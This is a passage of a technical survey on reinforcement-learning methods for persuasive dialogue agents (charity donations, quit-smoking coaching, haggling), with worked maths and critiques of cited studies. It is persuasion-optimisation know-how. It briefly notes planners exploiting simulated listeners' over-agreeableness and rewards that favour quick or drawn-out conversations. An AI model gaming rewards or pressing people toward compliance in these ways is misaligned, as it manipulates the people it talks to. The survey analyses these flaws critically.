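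Some movement is reasonable, because each reply adds evidence. But an estimate of something fixed should settle down as evidence accumulates, and a prediction that starts again from the latest exchange doesn't. Suppose one exchange reveals 10 percent of the variation in a trait, and that each exchange is an equally noisy, independent reading. Combining five exchanges would then reveal 36 percent, while the latest exchange alone would still reveal only 10. (The policy network has a memory of its own, so it may learn to combine the estimates to some extent.)

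The estimate may therefore follow the listener's mood or level of agreement. In Zeng and colleagues' sample conversation, the simulated listener says "I'd love to make some contributions". A network trained on human profiles could easily rate this listener as agreeable, when the remark mainly shows that the listener has just agreed. With simulated listeners, it isn't clear what a correct estimate would be. The language model playing the listener never filled in a questionnaire, and Zeng and colleagues say they don't assume it keeps a fixed personality.

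Arguably, the policy only needs a signal that helps it choose a strategy, even if that signal isn't a true measure of personality. If the "agreeableness" number rises when listeners are warming to the charity, and requests succeed more often at those moments, training will teach the policy to use that number.

I think this reply is right about the reward, but it still matters whether the profile describes a trait or a mood when the two call for different moves. A habitually polite listener may sound warm and never intend to give, while a sceptic who suddenly sounds warm may be ready for a request. A number that mixes trait and mood gives the policy the same value for both listeners. The distinction also matters if a designer saves the profile for the next conversation, because a passing mood would then be treated as a permanent trait.

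Researchers could check whether the estimate measures a trait. If it does, estimates for one person at different turns should resemble each other more than estimates for different people do. PersuasionForGood allows a stricter check. Its 1,285 participants filled 2,034 places in the conversations, so some must have taken part more than once, and their estimated traits should be similar across conversations.

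A designer can also keep the two kinds of information apart from the start. Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, do this for a program that sells car insurance renewals to the same customers year after year. Each customer has a fixed profile, consisting of an income bracket, a dominant Big Five trait and a general type such as "skeptical". Separate numbers follow the customer's trust and sensitivity to price. After each turn, the program blends the old value with a new signal:

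$$x_t = \beta x_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,x_t^{\text{signal}}.$$

With $\beta = 0.8$, for example, one very trusting reply (a signal of 1) would raise a trust value of 0.5 only to 0.6.

The evidence that this separation helps is weak. Kirti and colleagues had a language model rate the program's replies for persuasive appeal from 1 to 5. The full program scored 4.10, and removing the changing values lowered its score to 2.56. But removing any one of the other components lowered it to between 2.24 and 2.57, and the same language model with no memory at all scored 3.25. Since a program with most of its memory did worse than one with none, the drop may mean only that the remaining components work badly when one is missing. The customers were also largely simulated.

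### Current states and traits among 671 smokers

In *Persuading to Prepare for Quitting Smoking with a Virtual Coach*, Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2023) compared current states and traits using data from real people. A text-based coach called Sam talked to daily smokers in up to five sessions, a few days apart. In each session, Sam suggested a small activity, such as listing reasons to quit, and used one of five strategies: citing experts, citing peers, appealing to the smoker's commitment to quit, helping the smoker make an if-then plan, or no persuasion. In the next session, the smoker rated their effort on the activity from 0 to 10. The reward was −1 for no effort, 0 for average effort and 1 for maximum effort.

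Each decision in this process covers a whole session, rather than a single turn as in a charity conversation. The study produced 2,366 transitions from 671 people. Each transition consists of a state, a strategy, a reward and the next state.

Sam asked about the smoker's current state before choosing a strategy. Albers and colleagues reduced the answers to three yes-or-no features: whether the smoker wanted to do the activity, had something to prompt or remind them, and felt that they needed to do it. These give $2^3 = 8$ states. Smokers below average on all three features earned a mean reward of −0.52, which corresponds to about half the average effort. Those at or above average on all three earned 0.25.

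For traits, Albers and colleagues started with 31 characteristics measured before any persuasion, including personality, demographics and smoking habits. They again selected three: conscientiousness, smoking status and progress towards becoming physically active. Another version could also use *involvement*, meaning how interesting and personally relevant the smoker found the activities. They predicted each person's rewards from everyone else's data.

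| Information used, along with the strategy | Average error in predicted reward |
|---|---|
| Current state | 0.41 |
| Characteristics measured beforehand | 0.45 |
| Characteristics including involvement | 0.43 |

The 95 percent intervals for current states and prior characteristics did not overlap, so current states very probably predicted better. The intervals did overlap when involvement was added to the prior characteristics, but Sam could not have used involvement because the smokers rated it only after the last session. Albers and colleagues also tried 68 ways of combining current states with similarity between people. Even the best of these gave no credible improvement over current states alone.

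The practical advantage of current states is small. An error of 0.41 is about two points on the effort scale, and the difference between 0.41 and 0.45 is about a fifth of a point. The comparison also favoured current states, because Sam asked about the specific activity just before the smoker was due to do it. "I feel that I need to do the activity" is much closer to the outcome than a conscientiousness score. This is a good reason to ask the question, but it also means we can learn little from the result about traits in settings where nobody can ask.

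### Better predictions and better choices

A variable can predict the outcome well without helping the persuader choose. For a single decision, the gain from knowing a fact $z$ about the listener is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[r \mid a, z]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[r \mid a].$$

The first term is the expected reward when the persuader picks the best strategy for each value of $z$. The second is the expected reward when it uses the best single strategy for everyone.

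Suppose, with invented numbers, that smokers who want to do an activity put in 7 points of effort under every strategy, and the others put in 3. Whether a smoker wants to do the activity would then explain about half the variation in effort, but knowing this wouldn't help the persuader choose a strategy, because all strategies work equally well for each group. Now suppose that half the smokers put in 5.5 points after hearing from experts and 4.5 after hearing about peers, and that the other half do the opposite. A trait that separated these halves would explain only about 3 percent of the variation, but using it to choose the strategy would raise average effort by half a point.

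The smokers' data look more like the first case. In the 2022 paper on the same study, Albers and colleagues report that smokers with high involvement put 2.84 points more effort into the third activity than those with low involvement, under the algorithm that did best at that stage. Average effort on that activity differed by at most 0.29 points between the four algorithms for choosing a strategy.

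In that paper, Albers and colleagues also tested learned policies on people. Sam chose strategies at random in the first two sessions, and the researchers then divided the smokers into four groups, each with its own algorithm.

| How Sam chose a strategy | Effort on third activity | Effort on fourth activity |
|---|---|---|
| Best average reward over all smokers | 5.49 | 5.59 |
| Best average reward in the current state | 5.20 | 5.46 |
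| Best Q-value in the current state | 5.32 | 5.88 |
| Best Q-value, giving more weight to data from similar people | 5.29 | 5.11 |

The last algorithm measured similarity by the Big Five traits and by progress towards becoming physically active. Its group had the lowest effort on the fourth activity, and Albers and colleagues conclude that more personalisation can do harm. The evidence for this is weak. With about 130 people per group and a standard deviation of about 3 points, the gap of 0.77 between the last two algorithms is roughly twice its standard error, and it is the largest of several possible comparisons. On the third activity the same two algorithms were almost level. The algorithms also had little training data, with 516 reports for eight states and five strategies, or an average of about 13 per combination.

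The 2023 paper derived policies from all 2,366 transitions and tested them in simulation, not on people. The simulation ran for 100 steps and assumed that smokers would keep responding as they had in the study. The best policy reached a mean reward of 0.17 per step, compared with 0.02 for using all strategies equally often and −0.13 for the worst policy. Under the best policy, 63 percent of simulated smokers were in the most favourable state after 20 steps, and 7 percent were in the least favourable.

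These gaps are probably too large, because the same data was used both to choose the best policy and to score it. With 40 combinations of state and strategy, each average comes from about 59 reports. Even if all five strategies worked equally well, the highest of five such averages would exceed the true value by roughly 0.09, more than half the simulated gain of 0.15 over the average policy. The simulation also assumes that a strategy works as well the fiftieth time as the first, although Albers and colleagues note that repetition may weaken a message.

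Two further results suggest that the data aren't enough to determine which strategy is best in each state. In the 2022 paper, Albers and colleagues repeatedly drew 2,000 of the 2,366 transitions and computed the best policy from each draw. Two draws share about 85 percent of their data, yet Cohen's kappa for the agreement between the resulting policies was only 0.54 to 0.60. The three selected state features also all changed between analyses. With 516 reports, the Q-value method selected whether smokers thought the activity was a good thing, believed they could do it and knew why it mattered. With the full data, a similar method selected whether they wanted to do it, were prompted to do it and needed to do it.

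### Planning with a model of the listener

A persuader can also use an estimate of the listener to predict replies before choosing a strategy. *Simulating Before Planning* (He and Liu, 2025) presents a system that does this in three steps.

In the first step, the system guesses which of 16 personas the listener has. For the charity task, a persona combines finances (well-off or tight), personality (compassionate or rejecting), decision style (rational or emotional) and whether the listener is easy or hard to persuade. The system uses a *diffusion model*, which starts from random numbers and removes noise in small steps. After each reply it removes another tenth of the noise, guided by everything the listener has said so far. The persona doesn't change during the conversation, so the guess should improve as evidence accumulates, and in He and Liu's tests it generally did. The system then passes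 only the most probable persona to the later steps, so they can't account for how uncertain the guess is.

The second step forecasts the listener's reply to each available strategy. With $T = 10$ turns, the expected reply at turn $t$, in numerical form, is

$$\mu_t = \frac{T-t}{T-t+1}\,(z_{t-1} + z_a) + \frac{1}{T-t+1}\,z_T,$$

where $z_{t-1}$ represents the listener's last reply, $z_a$ the strategy and $z_T$ the persona. The persona has a weight of 10 percent in the first forecast, 50 percent in the ninth and 100 percent in the tenth. The formula therefore assumes that a conversation always ends where the persona dictates. At the last turn, the forecast is the same for every strategy, which is an odd assumption for a program that may be about to make its final request.

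In the third step, a planner combines the dialogue history, the persona and the forecasts to choose a strategy. Reinforcement learning trains only this planner.

He and Liu tested the system on 80 listener profiles, with a language model playing each listener. It succeeded in 59.8 percent of charity conversations, compared with 49.5 percent for TRIP, a planner that predicts the listener's next action but not the persona. The best alternative, a simpler method that prompts a language model to reason about the next strategy, reached 54.3 percent. The new system succeeded 52.5 percent of the time without the forecasts, and 50.0 percent without either the forecasts or the persona guess. The persona guess alone therefore added only 2.5 points, or two listeners in 80, and most of the gain came from using it to forecast replies.

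Forecasting seems to have hurt performance on a second task, emotional support. In the component tests, the full system succeeded 79.1 percent of the time, and the version without forecasts succeeded 83.2 percent of the time. In the main results, however, the full system's success rate is 83.2 percent, the same as the rate for the version without forecasts in the component tests.

These tests are close to a best case for using a listener's traits. Each listener was simulated by a language model following a written profile, and human raters found that the replies matched the profile in at least 95 percent of cases on the charity task. Traits such as "compassionate" and "easy to persuade" also come close to stating the outcome. An earlier planner succeeded with 82.5 percent of compassionate listeners and 35 percent of rejecting ones. Human listeners have more traits, which are harder to detect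 and less closely tied to donating, so estimating them will probably help less.

### When the state leaves something out

The listener's current states look more useful than general personality traits, mainly because they are more directly related to the decision. Practical facts about the listener's circumstances may be more useful still. In Zhang and colleagues' wildfire experiments, a resident named Mary is 77, cannot drive and needs a van to get out. No personality score would reveal this, and the program's summary of her recent utterances might not include it.

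Such an omission can lower the program's success rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the residents have no car. Urging people to leave at once persuades 80 percent of those with a car and 10 percent of those without. Offering a van persuades 60 percent of those with a car and 70 percent of those without. If the program knows who has a car, it can choose the better message for each resident and persuade 75 percent overall. Without that information, its best option is to offer everyone a van, which persuades 65 percent.

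The program may not find even that policy if it learns from records of human operators who knew which listeners had cars. They would have urged only car owners to leave and offered vans only to the others. In their records, urging works 80 percent of the time and offering a van 70 percent. A program whose state omits car ownership would estimate that urging works better, use it with everyone and succeed with only 45 percent. More records of the same kind would make it more confident in the wrong policy.

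Acting on wrong information about a listener can also make persuasion less successful. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, their program persuaded 92 percent of residents. Choosing a style of persuasion at random each turn persuaded 78 percent, and keeping to a style that did not fit the resident persuaded 51 percent. Part of the gap between 78 and 51 percent may come from never changing style, since random choice will sometimes find a suitable one.

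Choosing strategies at random while collecting data prevents the mistake in the van example. Residents with and without cars would hear both messages equally often, so the records would show the true averages of 45 percent for urging and 65 percent for offering a van, and the program would learn to offer everyone a van. To gain the remaining 10 points, it would have to find out who has a car, most easily by asking.

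## How is the best strategy for each turn computed?

A designer who knew exactly how listeners respond to each strategy could calculate the best policy without any trial and error. The method, *backward induction*, starts at the end of the conversation. Nothing follows the last turn, so the best strategy there is the one with the highest expected reward. For the turn before, the designer adds to each strategy's reward the value of the situation it leads to, and works back in this way to the greeting. With $k$ decisions left,

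$$Q_k(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{k-1}(s',a')\,\right], \qquad Q_0 = 0.$$

This is the Bellman equation for a finite horizon. $Q_k(s,a)$ is the Q-value of strategy $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and the expectation averages over the listener's possible replies.

The subscript $k$ is needed because the best move depends on how many turns remain, as in the earlier example of the request and the credibility appeal. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a driver stuck behind a queue of cars who earns 1 point for reaching an exit in time. Waiting in the queue moves the driver forward one place half the time. Overtaking works 80 percent of the time, but 10 percent of the time it causes a crash that ends the attempt. A persuader whose listener is close to agreeing may face a similar choice between a gentle move and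 a blunt request that could end the conversation.

Suppose the driver is one place from the exit. With one move left, overtaking is better (0.8 against 0.5). With two moves left and no discounting,

$$Q_2(\text{wait}) = 0.5 + 0.5(0.8) = 0.90,$$
$$Q_2(\text{overtake}) = 0.8 + 0.1(0.8) = 0.88.$$

The driver should now wait, and overtake only if waiting fails.

### Does the learner know how many turns remain?

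Zeng and colleagues give their policy 465 numbers, none of which is a turn counter. Most of them come from a *pooled* embedding of the dialogue, which usually means an average over several turns. This average has the same form however many turns go into it, so it doesn't show how many there were. The turn can still be partly inferred from the words, since greetings come early and instructions for donating come late. But a listener who warms to the charity on the third turn may produce nearly the same numbers as one who does so on the ninth.

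A learner that doesn't track how many turns remain can't distinguish a state with several turns left from the same state with none left. It learns an average of the two values, which is wrong in both cases. How much this hurts performance depends on the task. For example, with two moves left, a driver who always overtakes reaches the exit 88 percent of the time, only two percentage points below the best plan.

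Another of Pardo and colleagues' examples shows a larger loss. A program earns 1 point for jumping from A to B, then loses 1 point for every further step in B. The best plan is to wait in A and jump on the last step. If the program has no information about which step is the last, the best single action it can choose is to stay in A, which earns nothing. Last-minute pressure on a listener has similar rewards if it wins quick agreement that further conversation would undo.

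Adding the number of turns left as an input fixes this. If the turn limit never changes, a count of the turns so far works just as well. Pardo and colleagues added the remaining time to the inputs of a standard learning algorithm on 19 simulated control tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop, and reported better and more stable performance.

A network with memory could also learn to count turns. Zeng and colleagues describe a plain layer without memory in their main description, but they list a *gated recurrent unit*, which carries information from one turn to the next, in their settings. That network can count only if it receives the turns in order, but the usual training procedure draws single turns at random.

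### Why the exact method fails for text

Backward induction needs a value for every state that could arise. The virtual coach for smokers had eight states and five strategies, so a table of 40 values was enough. A conversation has far more possible states. Even if a designer discards the words and records only which of the 27 strategies the persuader used and which of 23 types of reply followed, each exchange has $27 \times 23 = 621$ possible forms. There are about 149 billion possible sequences of four exchanges, and two thousand training conversations would include almost none of them.

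The exact method also requires the probability of each reply, which nobody knows for human listeners. *Q-learning* uses observed replies instead. After each turn, it moves the Q-value of the strategy just used a little towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state.

Zeng and colleagues handle text by estimating Q-values with a neural network that takes the 465 numbers and produces a value for each strategy. Conversations with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the network can apply what it learned from one to another, even where it doesn't hold.

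### Building the network

Zeng and colleagues use a *dueling double deep Q-network*, or D3QN. The simplest version, a deep Q-network, learns from stored turns, each consisting of a state, a strategy, a reward and the next state. For each stored turn, training computes a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-),$$

and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between $y$ and its current estimate. On the last turn, the target is just the reward. If the training program omits that rule, it adds the value of turns that never take place.

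*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) explains two devices that keep this procedure stable. *Experience replay* stores turns in a memory and draws random batches from it. The batches are more varied than successive turns of one conversation, which resemble each other, and the program can reuse each turn many times. The *target network*, with parameters $\theta^-$, is a copy of the network that stays frozen for a while so that the target doesn't move with every update.

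Zeng and colleagues train for 20 epochs with batches of 64 turns and a learning rate of 0.001, and refresh the target network every 500 updates. These settings may leave little time for a late reward to affect early decisions. The estimate for the fourth decision depends on the target network's estimate for the fifth, which changes only at a refresh, so the effect of a reward moves back about one decision per refresh. Two thousand conversations with five decisions each would give 10,000 stored turns. If an epoch is one pass through them, 20 epochs make about 3,100 updates and six refreshes. A reward that arrives only at the fifth decision needs four refreshes to affect the first. Zeng and colleagues also give rewards during the conversation, which reduces the problem.

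#### Choosing with one network and scoring with another

The maximum in the target creates a bias. Estimates contain errors, and the highest of 27 estimates is likely to be one whose error is positive. Van Hasselt and colleagues cite a formula for the case in which all $m$ actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The target is then too high by as much as

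$$\gamma\,\epsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

For 27 strategies, errors of up to 0.1 and a discount of 0.99, the excess is about 0.09. It carries over into the targets for earlier turns, and if the errors are equally large at each turn, it grows to about 0.36 after four steps back.

Estimates for rarely used strategies tend to be noisier, so taking the maximum favours situations in which the program has the least data. Overestimating every strategy by the same amount would do no harm, because their ranking would stay the same.

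*Double* selection splits the job. The network in training (the *online* network) picks the next strategy, and the target network supplies its value:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\big).$$

Suppose the reward is 0.2 and the target network gives a value of 0.6 to the strategy that the online network picks. The target is

$$0.2 + 0.99(0.6) = 0.794.$$

If the target network's highest value for any strategy is 0.8, a plain maximum would give

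$$0.2 + 0.99(0.8) = 0.992.$$

For a strategy with a current estimate of 0.7, the plain maximum would give a correction of 0.292, about three times the 0.094 from double selection. The 0.8 could still be accurate, but the maximum selects it because it is high, so it is more likely to be an overestimate. The target network is an older copy of the online network and shares some of its errors, so *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes double selection as only a partial cure.

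#### Separating the situation from the strategy

Sometimes the choice of strategy hardly matters. A listener who has already decided to give may do so after a thank-you, a fact about the charity or a compliment. The *dueling* design uses this by splitting the network into two branches. One estimates how good the situation is, $V(s)$, and the other estimates how much better or worse each strategy is, $A(s,a)$. The network then combines them:

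$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \left(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\right).$$

Suppose there are three strategies, the value is 0.5 and the advantages are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. The average advantage is 0.1, so the Q-values are

$$0.5 + (0.3 - 0.1) = 0.7,$$
$$0.5 + (0.1 - 0.1) = 0.5,$$
$$0.5 + (-0.1 - 0.1) = 0.3.$$

Subtracting the average advantage ensures that each set of Q-values can be split into a value and advantages in only one way. Without it, a value of 0.6 with advantages of 0.2, 0.0 and −0.2 would give the same Q-values (0.8, 0.6 and 0.4) as a value of 0.5 with advantages of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, so the network could drift between the two. The subtraction also makes the "value" the average of the Q-values (0.6 here) rather than the value of the best action (0.8), as *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) points out.

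One observed turn now improves the estimate of $V(s)$, and with it the estimates for all 27 strategies. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea in a simulated corridor with 5, 10 or 20 actions, where those beyond the first 5 did nothing. The dueling network learned about as fast as an ordinary one when there were 5 actions, and did better when there were 10 or 20. The design therefore seems well suited to a list of 27 partly interchangeable strategies. But Zeng and colleagues compared different rewards and states, not different networks, so their results don't show whether the dueling design or double selection helped.

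### Learning only from stored conversations

A program that keeps talking to listeners can correct its overestimates. If it overrates a guilt appeal, it will use one, see it fail and lower the estimate. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the program learns only from stored conversations, so it can't correct its estimates this way.

Overestimation is worst for strategies that nobody tried in a given situation, because the network extrapolates their values from other cases. Suppose the strategies in the data have Q-values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the network gives an untried one 0.95. Taking the maximum selects 0.95, and the inflated value spreads to earlier turns. Double selection offers limited protection, since the frozen copy may overestimate the same strategy.

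Zeng and colleagues choose practice strategies at random, which reduces this risk except for moves that their agenda rules out, such as a fourth request for a donation.

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the problem by never evaluating an untried action during training. Their method fits a separate value $V(s)$ to the Q-values of actions in the data, using a lopsided squared error:

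$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the stored data, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.9$, a Q-value above $V(s)$ counts nine times as much as one equally far below it, which pulls $V(s)$ towards the values of the better actions. This makes $V(s)$ an *expectile*, a kind of average weighted towards high or low values.

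If the strategies worth 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 appear equally often in the data, $V(s)$ at $\tau = 0.5$ is their ordinary average, 0.5. It rises to about 0.56 at $\tau = 0.7$, 0.65 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 0.69 at $\tau = 0.99$. The calculation leaves out the untried strategy and its imaginary 0.95. A $\tau$ close to 1 gives nearly the best value in the data but relies heavily on a few high estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a balance between using the best observed actions and limiting noise.

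The Q-values themselves use an ordinary squared error:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\right].$$

Kostrikov and colleagues average over outcomes first and favour the better actions only afterwards, so that a lucky outcome doesn't make a strategy look effective. Suppose a guilt appeal fails with nine listeners and appears to succeed with a tenth, who was going to give anyway. A lopsided error applied directly to the outcomes would give too much weight to the tenth.

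A final step trains a policy to imitate the stored choices, weighting each by $\exp(\beta(Q - V))$. A large $\beta$ makes the policy copy mainly the best choices, and a $\beta$ near zero makes it copy them all about equally. Zhang and colleagues train their wildfire program with implicit Q-learning but skip this step. Their program instead picks the persona with the highest Q-value, so its choice may again rely on Q-values for combinations of persona and resident that the data don't contain.

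*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the lesson as improvement without "maximizing over unsupported actions". Avoiding these actions limits the policy, which can combine good moves from different conversations but can't discover a strategy that nobody used. The method also doesn't remove the bias that arises when human persuaders chose their strategies using facts missing from the state.

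#### Using the values as advice

In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) apply implicit Q-learning to charity appeals but do not use Q-values to choose the strategy. They collected 2,500 conversations between a simple language-model persuader and a simulated sceptical donor, who gave 21 cents on average. They then used these conversations to train a small network to estimate the probability that a proposed strategy leads to a described outcome.

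In a new conversation, GPT-4 proposes a strategy and describes four possible outcomes, some good and some bad. The network estimates the probability of each, and GPT-4 can then revise its proposal. In one example, the persuader planned to list the charity's achievements for a listener who thought donations were a waste of money. The network estimated a 58 percent chance that the listener would stay unconvinced, and the persuader decided to offer financial reports instead.

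Simulated donors gave this system 87 cents on average, compared with 54 cents for GPT-4 reasoning on its own. The average was only 53 cents when the network supplied a single probability of success instead of probabilities for several described outcomes. Apparently, a score for the proposed strategy was of little use to the language model without information about what might go wrong. Each average comes from 100 simulated conversations, so the 34-cent difference between the two versions of the network is stronger evidence than the smaller gaps between systems.

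### Training a small planner for a large model

In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train the policy directly, without Q-values. Their planner, PPDPP, is a small language model (RoBERTa) that reads the dialogue and gives a probability for each strategy. The program converts the chosen strategy into an instruction for a much larger model, which writes the reply and is not trained.

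The planner first learns to predict the strategies that humans used. It then practises in conversations between two copies of ChatGPT, while a third judges whether the goal has been met. Each unfinished turn costs 0.1 points, and the judge's score is the final reward. The *policy gradient* method raises the probability of strategies in proportion to the total reward that followed:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

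where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $R_t$ is the total reward from turn $t$ onwards. Some newer systems use group-relative policy optimisation, which compares several attempts at the same task with each other.

Most of the computation happens during training. Once the planner is in use, the large model processes about as much text as it would without one, while a rival method that rehearsed each new case several times required about six times as much. In tests with a 2023 version of ChatGPT and simulated users, Deng and colleagues' planner raised the success rate from 77 to 85 percent in emotional support and from 69 to 84 percent in language tutoring. They did not test charity appeals.

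In the third task, haggling over second-hand goods, the planner's optimised policy drove a harder bargain and accepted more failed deals. Reinforcement learning raised the buyer's average share of the disputed price range from 23 to 34 percent, counting failed deals as zero, while the proportion of conversations that ended in a deal fell from 66 to 61 percent. Dividing the average share by the proportion of completed deals shows that the buyer's share of each completed deal rose from about 34 to 55 percent.

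### Searching during the conversation

A planner can also compute its strategy during the conversation, before each reply. Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, call their version GDP-Zero because it involves no training. ChatGPT suggests strategies, plays both sides of several possible continuations and estimates how well they are going. For each estimate, the program adds to the simulated conversation a question about donating and samples ten answers, which it scores from −1 (a refusal) to 1 (a donation). GDP-Zero therefore maximises the simulated listener's willingness to donate if asked at that point, and the estimate does not depend on how many turns are left.

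The search has to divide its effort between strategies that look good and strategies it has barely tried. It follows the one with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{a'} N(s,a')}}{1 + N(s,a)},$$

where $N$ counts earlier visits. With $c = 1$ and nine visits so far, a strategy with an estimate of 0.4 and eight visits scores 0.73. One with an estimate of 0.1 and a single visit scores 1.6, so the search tries it next. At the end, the program uses the most visited strategy.

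GDP-Zero stores sequences of strategies and generates up to three different continuations for each, because a simulated reply can be odd and a fixed tree would build every later step on it. When Yu and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, removing this feature reduced persuasiveness the most.

Ten simulations took 36 seconds and brought almost no benefit at the basic settings. ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred the planned reply to an unplanned one 51 percent of the time. Fifty simulations raised this to 59 percent but took 740 seconds. For live conversations, Yu and colleagues cut the list to seven strategies and used ten simulations, with a wait of about 35 seconds per turn. Forty people talked to GDP-Zero and 35 to plain ChatGPT. On average, GDP-Zero's users rated it more convincing (4.38 against 4.10 out of 5) and less manipulative (2.29 against 2.96). They put their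 probability of donating at 79 percent, against 73 percent for ChatGPT's users, but the difference was not significant. These results are for a 2023 model, and the waiting times in particular are out of date.

#### Learning from the best rehearsal

In *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulate whole conversations instead of building a tree. Their method, *nested rollout policy adaptation*, gives every strategy a weight and samples strategies according to those weights until the simulated conversation ends. A successful conversation scores 1 point, minus 0.001 for each turn. The program keeps the best sequence so far and raises the weights of the strategies in it. For each step of that sequence, it adds $\alpha(1 - P(a))$ to the weight of the strategy used, $a$, and subtracts $\alpha P(a')$ from the weight of every other strategy $a'$, where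 $P$ is a strategy's current probability. With three equally likely strategies and $\alpha = 1$, one step raises the chosen strategy's probability from 33 to 58 percent.

This is level 1 of the search, which runs up to ten rehearsals. Level 2 repeats level 1 up to ten times, starting each round from improved weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared both levels against GDP-Zero on 154 turns from PersuasionForGood, using GPT-4o-mini to plan and an older ChatGPT model to judge.

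| Planner | Running time | Preferred to an unplanned reply |
|---|---|---|
| GDP-Zero, 50 simulations | 636 seconds | 58.7% |
| Nested search, level 1 | 239 seconds | 68.6% |
| Nested search, level 2 | 1,039 seconds | 77.5% |

Level 1 was therefore faster and better than GDP-Zero on this measure, which assesses single replies, not donations. Human raters also preferred level 2 to level 1 for charity appeals.

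Two features of the algorithm make me doubt that it finds the best sequence. First, the published version keeps one weight per strategy, regardless of the turn or the listener's last reply. It can learn that credibility appeals and requests both help, but not that the appeal should come first. Second, the program keeps only the single best rehearsal, so it can choose a sequence that succeeded by luck, whereas implicit Q-learning averages out such luck. If a random sequence succeeds 30 percent of the time, ten rehearsals will include at least one success 97 percent of the time. The program keeps the shortest successful sequence, even if that sequence would usually fail.

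On emotional support, tutoring and haggling, nested search succeeded in every simulated conversation, while PPDPP succeeded in 85, 84 and 61 percent. However, the same family of language models played the listener in both the rehearsals and the test, so the search can exploit weaknesses that a person may not share, such as a tendency to agree too easily. In haggling, level 2, which searches more than level 1, closed deals in fewer turns, but the buyer's share fell from 64 to 52 percent. The reward included a bonus for speed but didn't take price into account.

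## Which outcomes should be rewarded, and when?

The haggling results showed that a program can neglect whatever its reward leaves out, so the designer of a persuasion program has to decide what to reward. An *outcome reward* depends on the result of the conversation, such as a donation, while a *process reward* is given turn by turn for signs of progress, such as a friendlier reply.

### One reward at the end, or one at every turn

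Outcome rewards reinforce what the designer wants but give the learner little guidance. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for conversations with upset users, explains that some replies may calm the user and others may make things worse, but a single final score can't distinguish them. Outcome rewards are also *sparse*. If a learner early in training persuades one listener in 20, then 81 percent of its batches of four conversations contain no success to learn from.

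Process rewards fill this gap, but they can reward the same success several times. Suppose a persuader makes five decisions. One policy pushes for a quick yes and gets it on turn two, and 40 percent of its listeners then donate. Another policy answers the listener's doubts first and gets its yes on turn five, and 80 percent then donate. The table shows each policy's average total reward, without discounting.

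| Reward | Yes on turn two | Yes on turn five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a donation | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The same, plus 1 point on every turn while the agreement stands | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| The same, plus 1 point once, when the listener agrees | 1.4 | 1.8 |

With the reward in the middle row, training would favour the policy that raises half as much money. Its listeners agree early, so it receives the point for agreement four times.

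Scores for the persuader's conduct can cause a similar problem. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) trains customer-service programs with a score for each reply, based on principles such as empathy and compliance with company rules. If a designer adds up positive scores, a program can earn more by talking longer. *EIBench* instead rewards the improvement in the user's state after each reply, so the program earns nothing for a user who was calm from the start. It uses these rewards only in training and evaluates the finished program by the outcome alone.

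### Agreement, donations and changes of mind

Zeng and colleagues combine three terms in the reward for each turn:

$$r_t = 0.4\,r_{\text{agree}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{donate}} - 0.2\,r_{\text{change}}.$$

The terms stand for agreement to donate, the amount donated and a penalty for changes of mind. The accompanying text makes clear that the first term is agreement, but the published equation has $r_{\text{change}}$ there as well. Taken literally, the equation would reward changes of mind with a net weight of $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$.

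Donations above \$2 count as \$2, which Zeng and colleagues report was the full payment. The cap also prevents the program from getting a huge reward when a simulated listener, who has no money, promises \$500.

Zeng and colleagues chose the weights from experience and don't state the units of each term. The size of their prediction errors suggests that they measured donations in dollars. If so, and a yes counts as 1, a yes adds 0.4 to the reward, while the average human donation of 35 cents adds 0.14. A policy could then gain more by getting additional listeners to say yes than by getting willing listeners to give more.

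The program receives this reward at every step, so it may also be rewarded several times for one agreement. In the sample conversation, the listener agrees after the persuader's third turn of five. The listener's statement stays in the transcript, so a model that estimates agreement from the transcript could give a high score on each remaining turn.

### Rewards from weak predictors

No money changes hands in a simulated conversation, so Zeng and colleagues train three small neural networks to estimate the reward terms from the text. They tested these *reward predictors* by cross-validation: they split the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, in rotation. Their main measure is

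$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \hat r_i)^2}{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2},$$

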